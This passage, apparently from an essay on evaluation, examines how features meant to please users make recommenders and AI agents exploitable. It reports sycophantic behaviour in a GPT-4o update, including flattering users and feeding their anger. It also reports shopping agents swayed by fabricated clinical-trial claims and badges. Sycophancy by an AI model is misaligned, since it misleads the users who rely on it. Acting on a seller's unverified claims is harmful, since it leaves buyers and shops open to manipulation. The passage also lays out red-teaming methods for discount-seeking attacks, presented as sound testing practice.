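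Some later work studies attacks on explanations rather than attacks that use them. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that poisoned data can make explanations recommend more demanding changes to people who want a different decision, such as rejected loan applicants. *Stability of Explainable Recommendation* (2024) found that tampering with a recommender's parameters can make its explanations worse. Both findings are reasons to distrust an explanation, but neither shows whether giving users one helps an attacker.

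### Feedback buttons

Buttons such as Dislike are meant to let people shape what they see, but many users suspect that they do nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested this on YouTube with data from 22,722 volunteers. In a randomized experiment, volunteers rejected videos they didn't want, and the researchers counted how often YouTube later recommended similar ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%. Dislike prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. In December 2021, one volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Months later, YouTube was still recommending videos to that volunteer about people who had swallowed strange things.

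The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of software flaws, lists an attack on Twitter's recommendation algorithm as *CVE-2023-29218*. According to the entry, groups of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by agreeing to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and people did this in March and April 2023. The database's analysts rated the attack as simple and requiring no special access. Twitter replied that letting these signals affect ranking was a deliberate design decision, not a vulnerability. The two positions are compatible, since a feature can work as designed and still be exploitable. The entry doesn't record how many accounts took part or how much of their audience the targets lost.

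The site, now called X, has since changed its algorithm. According to a description quoted in imkingginger's blog post *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, the new model learns from how often people block, mute and report an author, and penalizes that author's later posts. This is weak evidence, but if the description is accurate, the same attack may still work.

When a button for rejecting posts has a strong effect, it is more useful to both users and attackers. Suppose a platform shows a post to fewer people once 2% of its viewers have rejected it. If 10,000 ordinary people see a post and 50 reject it, the rate is 0.5% and the post keeps its reach. A group with 200 accounts can raise the rate to about 2.5%, enough to reduce the post's reach. If the platform raises the threshold to 5%, the group needs about 475 accounts, but posts that 4% of honest viewers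 reject also keep their reach.

The conflict is much milder when a click changes only the clicker's own feed. An attacker who rejects a thousand videos then spoils only their own recommendations, so YouTube could make its buttons affect the clicker's feed far more strongly at little risk. The danger comes from counting a click against an item or author in everyone's feed. Platforms have a good reason to do that, because a post that many people reject is often bad. But they could count clicks more cautiously for this purpose than for the clicker's own feed, for instance by giving less weight to new accounts or to accounts that always act together. The two effects can't be perfectly separated in a system that learns each person's tastes from everyone else's behaviour.

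### Ranking for pleasant interaction

A ranking rule can be exploited without fake accounts or coordinated clicks. In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed by how many "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to produce. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report from internal documents that helping users was only part of the company's motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

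Facebook built the first version of its scoring system in little more than a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and studied which kinds of feedback led people to post more. An internal note gives these values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
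| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some substance (about five different words or more) | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Under this system, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two proper comments earns 160 points before the adjustment for closeness. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 10 likes, 20 angry faces and 30 comments earns 1,010, or 303 after the adjustment if all the quarrelling is between strangers. The points measured how much people responded to a post, which is a poor guide to whether they enjoyed it.

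Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of Facebook's change. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

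These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame an algorithm. But Facebook's own analysis supported their accounts. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimization will have "some ways that it gets exploited or taken advantage of".

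Facebook fixed parts of the system slowly. In spring 2020, it stopped giving civic and health posts a boost when people were likely to pass them on through long chains of reshares. When staff proposed extending this change to other topics, Zuckerberg declined if it would noticeably reduce interactions. The company had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and it reduced it to zero around October 2020. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. This is the closest thing to a test with and without the extra weight for anger, and it suggests that the original five points had gained Facebook very little.

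Facebook could also halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but this fix failed because some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top of the feed. A fixed ceiling on the score would have worked better.

Reason (2021) objects that coverage of the angry emoji left out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight and people used far more often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. That is a fair point about the average feed, where the extra weight mostly rewarded posts that people loved. It matters less for exploitation, because a publisher can choose to make posts that provoke anger. An angry comment also had six times the weight of an angry emoji, so cutting the emoji's weight to zero left most of the reward for starting a quarrel in place.

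### Shopping agents and conversational recommenders

People increasingly ask a chatbot which product is best, or have an agent choose one for them. This saves effort, but it also lets sellers write their product pages for the agent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the price premium a single sentence can support. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the premium for headphones.

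| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair. Claude Sonnet also favoured the product that experts recommended when prices were equal, but its figures were low because it stopped doing so as soon as that product cost slightly more.

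Counting how often a model chooses a product would have hidden most of these differences. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the product with the best-seller claim, and it almost always chose a product with a plain factual sentence, even though that sentence was worth only 2%.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models a choice between a well-known skincare brand and invented ones. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials where ten products differed only in name. An invented brand normally won about 4% of head-to-head comparisons. This rose to 73% when its description cited evidence the researchers had made up, such as a clinical trial, and to 51% when it included customer testimonials. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, raised it only to 10–13%. The made-up evidence had about the same effect as a 15% discount.

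Rewriting product descriptions honestly helps sellers less reliably. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had one model rewrite descriptions to appeal to another without inventing features. The rewrites raised a product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. In three-quarters of cases, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest gain was 23.6 points.

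The platform has more influence than the seller's wording does. In the same mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%. The badge is meant to help shoppers, so anyone who can get one undeservedly can exploit it. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 five times as likely to choose it. This preference is more likely a shortcut than an attempt to help the shopper.

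### Whether deference is the cause

If agents gave in to sellers out of agreeableness, they should respond to sales pressure, but most of these models hardly did. GPT-4o mini was a partial exception, choosing the invented brand in 25–34% of the trials that used sales pressure. Agents also responded less to irrelevant claims. When Buecheler and colleagues gave a coffee machine a recommendation from "audio experts", it was worth only 1.9% to GPT-4o, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from suitable experts.

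The agents' weakness seems to be that they treat a seller's claims as evidence without checking them. This fits Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that an apparently credible source sways models more than the user does. Agents are evidently sensitive to wording as well. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that 1 in 10 buyers returns, although both descriptions state the same fact. When nothing else separates two products, agents choose the famous brand or the first one listed. None of these experiments compared a model with a more agreeable version of itself, so friendliness could still play a small part.

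Deference better explains how chatbots respond to their own users' wishes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot on 30 decisions, varying which way the user leaned in the opening message. The chatbot tended to agree with the user in 26 of the 30 and to disagree in one. It can't have been judging the options on their merits if it supported both leanings. A seller might therefore face little resistance from the chatbot once advertising has persuaded the customer.

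Following a user's wishes can also protect the user. The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke an instruction about budget, colour or brand. When told to put price first, they gave more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge. Telling them to ignore a product's position had little effect.

Sellers may also cancel out one another's efforts. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand cited evidence, but recovered to 94% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished the invented brands from one another. Still, no brand could safely stop, since invented brands that cited no evidence got no recommendations when their rivals cited it. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms verify the sources of such claims, which would remove the reward for inventing a clinical trial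 while letting sellers with a real one keep their advantage.

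## How evaluations should treat behaviour added for users

Critics of the pass attack thought it unfair to count losses caused by the program's polite behaviour, and the researchers answered that they had switched the polite options off. Both sides assumed that a fair test leaves such behaviour out, which is right for some purposes. A developer who wants to know how well a network evaluates positions should switch off anything that interferes with its play, and so should a company that plans to build its own product on somebody else's model. But anyone who plays against the program, including an attacker, faces the version with the added behaviour.

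Finding out how much a comfort feature adds to the risk requires testing the system with the feature on and with it off. A shop owner needs the test with it on to learn how much the shop's agent might give away, but the developer can't tell from that test alone whether the feature is to blame. Any published result should state which version the testers used. In April 2025, two large companies got into trouble over how they tested or reported on their models. OpenAI released an adjustment whose main fault its tests couldn't detect, and Meta advertised a ranking earned by an adjusted model it hadn't released.

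### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, and relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, from 2 May, OpenAI gave a broader explanation. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The sycophantic update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

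Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and other subjects. Experienced staff also chatted with it in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences and how they used it.

The question sets and the A/B test both gave good results, but the staff were less sure. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Despite these doubts, OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering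 people, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The A/B test compared the model with and without the adjustment on real people, but it scored the two versions by user approval, which sycophancy tends to win. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. The company needed a measure that flattery can't improve, such as how often the model corrects a user who is wrong.

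OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

These steps would probably have caught the April update. But none of them involves searching for ways to make the model give in, so a model could pass and still yield to a user who found the right words. Pulipaka and colleagues' results for the much later GPT-6-Astra show that the problem persists.

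### The Llama 4 leaderboard

Users of Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its models, Maverick, ranked second. But the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", different from the Maverick that developers could download. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd once the site had tested it. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores.

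Meta soon acknowledged the tuning. In Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

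A friendly manner probably helped the experimental version. In the more than 2,000 contests that the site's organisers published, its answers tended to be long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Adjusting for length and formatting moved it from second place to fifth. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that when a further analysis also adjusted for emojis and tone, the experimental Maverick again lost places, while more neutral models gained them. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The analysts acknowledge that cheerful answers may also have been better. But if even part of the effect comes from tone, developers who want a high ranking have a reason to make their models more effusive.

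The organisers complained that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, they promised to add the released version and tighten their rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since September 2025 labelled scores from anonymous pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers list a model shortly before its general release only if they confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

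This rule would have excluded the experimental Maverick. But the developer may choose the system prompt for the test, and the policy doesn't require the developer's own app to use the same one, so a model with the same weights could respond in a different manner in the app.

Developers may also test several variants before choosing one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release, and argued that letting developers choose which scores to disclose biases the ranking. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for. That answers the charge of favouritism, but choosing the highest of many scores still favours lucky ones. If the 27 variants were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points,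 the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release remove this luck, so the "preliminary" label is a sensible remedy for it, but they don't remove the advantage of picking the variant voters find most charming.

The April ranking measured how much voters liked a version of the model that companies couldn't download. It didn't measure how either version treats a customer who wants a discount, which matters to a company choosing a model for its sales agent.

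### Measuring what a concession costs

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is a better example of how to test a concession. The program learned by playing itself, and in 2017 its developers saved computing time by letting it resign games it was clearly losing. It might still have won some of those games. To find out how often this happened, the developers switched resignation off in a tenth of the games and played them to the end, which gave them about 2,500 test games in each training round of 25,000. The system then adjusted the point at which it resigned to keep wrongly resigned games below 5%.

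A shop could do the same with discounts. It would withhold the discount in a random tenth of the conversations where its agent would normally offer one, and record whether the customer buys anyway. If half of these customers still buy, half of the discounts are wasted. The shop can run this check permanently at little cost, and a rise in the wasted share would be an early sign that customers have learned to ask for discounts they don't need.

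Such a check measures how much harm a concession does in ordinary use, not how easily it can be exploited. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was a copy of itself, which gained nothing from provoking a mistaken resignation and didn't try to. The 5% limit on mistaken resignations therefore applied only to positions that arose in self-play. An attacker would look for other positions that the program wrongly judges to be lost.

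The check can also underestimate how much a program loses by resigning to a weaker opponent. A strong opponent will usually win if the program plays on, so resigning loses little. But the programs built to attack KataGo lose to amateurs, so a program that resigned to one of them would often give up a game it could still win.

### Testing both versions against an attacker

To measure how much a feature adds to a system's exploitability, testers need to run the system with and without the feature, testing each version with ordinary users and with an attacker trained against that version. Suppose a sales agent's system prompt gives it a warm manner. The invented figures below are the share of conversations in which the agent grants a $10 discount it should have refused.

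| | Ordinary customers | Attacker trained against that version |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm manner off** | 1.0% | 12% |
| **Warm manner on** | 1.2% | 30% |

Warmth costs the shop an extra two cents a conversation (0.2 percentage points) with ordinary customers and an extra $1.80 (18 points) with an attacker. The $1.80 is the estimate of how much the warm manner adds to the agent's exploitability.

Any single row or column of the table would be misleading. A tester who tried only ordinary customers would conclude that the warm manner does almost no harm. One who attacked only the warm version would blame warmth for the full 30% failure rate, although the agent would still give way in 12% of attacks without it. The shop needs another way to prevent those failures.

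The table also distinguishes a feature that attackers can exploit from one that makes the system worse for everybody. If warmth had raised the ordinary figure from 1% to 19% and the attack figure from 12% to 30%, attackers would gain just as much, but so would customers who weren't trying to exploit the system. Mistral-Small came close to that pattern in the warmth experiment.

The testers have to train a new attacker for each version of the agent, because an attacker learns tricks that suit the version it was trained against. Suppose an attacker trained against the warm agent wins a discount in 30% of conversations with that agent and 3% of conversations with the plain one, while an attacker trained against the plain agent wins a discount from it in 12% of conversations. Warmth then adds 18 points, but testers who used only the first attacker would measure 27.

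Go provides a real and more extreme case. The pass attack never beat the patched KataGo, but a new attacker trained by Wang and colleagues won all 1,048 games against the patched version when it played without search. Testing only the old attack would have made it seem that the patch had solved the problem.

Both attackers should have similar resources, and testers should report how much computing power each attack required as well as how often it worked. Wang and colleagues tracked the attacker's training time for this reason, and their attack on the patched version took roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the pass attack. Part of that extra training prepared the attacker for versions that look ahead, so the patch accounts for only some of the difference. A change that does not lower the highest win rate can still be worthwhile if it makes the attack much harder to find.

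Each attack figure is only a minimum, so testers need more than one attacker per version. Suppose three attackers win discounts in 9%, 11% and 12% of conversations with the plain agent, and three others win them in 24%, 28% and 30% of conversations with the warm one. Bad luck in training is unlikely to explain that gap. If the two sets of results overlap, the testers can't be confident that warmth matters. They should also rerun the best attacker in new conversations before quoting its score, for the same reason that Arena collects new votes after a release.

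Testers need few conversations for the attack half of the table. With 100 conversations per version, they would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 30%. They would need about 43,000 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.2%.

### Patches and personality settings

These results apply only to the versions the testers used. If a developer patches the agent, repeating the old attack is a good first check, but only a new search can show whether the patch has moved the weakness elsewhere. The developer should also repeat the test with ordinary customers, because a patch that makes the agent refuse more discounts may make it refuse legitimate ones.

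OpenAI's experience is a reason to test changes together even when each has passed alone. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally had this effect. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss such cases, so if a product remembers its users, some of the test accounts should have past conversations.

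Personality settings increase the number of versions to test. After the April update, OpenAI announced that users would be able to choose from several default personalities, since no single one could suit its 500 million weekly users. This gives users more control, but it may also let an attacker choose the version that is easiest to exploit.

Suppose an app has six personalities. An attacker can win a concession in 12% of conversations with each of five of them, and in 30% with the sixth, which only 2% of users choose. Weighted by how many people use each one, the average is 12.4%. But the app's exploitability is 30%, because an attacker will select the sixth. A developer that lets users choose therefore needs to test every personality, however unpopular, and publish the worst result as well as the average. A shop that fixes the personality for its customers needs only the result for that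 one.

### What official guidance covers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Formally, it covers models, not the systems companies build from them. But companies that sign it accept that a model's effects also depend on the software around it, and they agree to monitor their own models inside any products they run.

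Several of its rules resemble parts of the two-by-two test. Companies must test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including similar tools and surrounding software, and with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would have. They must also test their safety measures under attack, and compare the risk with those measures in place against the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. This is close to comparing a model with a feature on and off, except that the feature is a guardrail rather than something added to please users.

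Under the code, evaluators get the system prompt and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, where appropriate. Someone studying a friendly manner would need a version without it, which the code doesn't provide for. Outside testers can write a colder system prompt if the developer lets them replace the original, but they can't undo a personality trained into the model.

The code is stricter about updates. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for safety, it has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. One of the code's examples is further training of a finished model, so in principle this could apply to an update like OpenAI's. But the code is concerned with large-scale risks, and the four that companies must always consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful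 manipulation of people. A very sycophantic chatbot might raise concerns about manipulation or public mental health, which the code also mentions, but a shop agent that gives away its stock wouldn't count as a large-scale risk.

A friendlier model might also avoid outside evaluation through an exemption for models similar to one the company has already judged safe. Two conditions are that the model scores no higher on capability tests and has no known differences in behaviour that could materially increase the risk. Most of the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment could have met the first condition, because their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The second condition should exclude a model with a dangerous change in personality, but only if the company has looked for one.

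Guidance on benchmarks mostly covers how systems behave with ordinary users. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes that includes the UK AI Security Institute, leaves out tests of agents and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 2026. An evaluator could follow good guidance on benchmarks without ever testing the product against an attacker.

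In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from people who run evaluations and people who use the reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists. These readers have good reason to ask whether a report describes the model or the product they are about to buy, and whether the evaluation included attacks on it.

Developers already use some methods that would suit these tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported methods with the European code's requirements. The methods include giving a model flexible limits on how much text it can produce in cybersecurity tests, and counting a success if any of five attempts works. Counting this way would be just as useful for concessions, because if a plea for a discount works in one conversation out of ten,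 a customer who can try five times has a 41% chance of getting it. But the companies used these methods to test whether models could do something dangerous, not whether users could talk them into giving something away.

### Cost, changing products and too many versions

The most obvious objection to training a capable attacker for every version is that it could be very expensive. The cyclic attack on KataGo cost about 14% as much as training KataGo did. If attacking a leading chatbot took the same share of its training cost, most testers couldn't afford it.

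Many useful attacks take far fewer resources. The journalists who emptied the newsroom shop needed only a chat window and some free time. A company could hire a few people to haggle with its agent and let them keep a share of any discount they win, so that they have the same motive as a real attacker. If they succeed, the company has found a weakness at little expense, but it learns less if they fail, because somebody with more time might do better.

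Testing effort should also depend on what the system can give away. The European code applies this principle to severe risks, and it makes sense for ordinary products too. Testers should attack an agent that can issue refunds more thoroughly than one that can only recommend a film. If separate software limits the agent's total discounts to $50 a day, the shop knows the most it can lose through them, and its testers can spend their time trying to get around the limit.

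Another objection is that products change faster than anyone can test them. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most of the evaluations it requires. OpenAI was making major updates to GPT-4o at a rate of five a year. If each needed a complete evaluation, testing would take at least 100 working days a year. Developers also change system prompts and tools between major updates.

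Not every change needs the full test. A developer can save every successful attack and rerun the collection automatically after each update. It can search for new attacks only when it changes training, memory, tools or the agent's authority to spend money. The European code similarly lets companies reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Some risk remains between searches, since an apparently harmless change might create a new weakness. A developer can reduce the damage by releasing updates to a few users first and keeping the old version ready, as OpenAI did, although reverting doesn't recover goods that the agent has already given away.

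Constant change gives some protection, because it can break an attacker's method too. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because an attack can survive much larger changes than a new system prompt. Wang and colleagues' cyclic attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

The number of possible versions is a harder problem. An app with six personalities and four sliders, each with three positions, has 486 combinations, and running the complete two-by-two test on all of them would be impractical. But 18 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every possible pair of settings, so testers can find any weakness that depends on one or two settings. They could still miss one that depends on three or more.

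Where users control the settings, testers can also let the attacker choose them along with its words. A single search can then cover all 486 combinations and concentrate on those easiest to exploit. This finds a weak combination but doesn't show which setting is responsible. To find out, testers can change the settings in that combination one at a time, train a new attacker after each change, and see which change reduces the attacker's winnings most.
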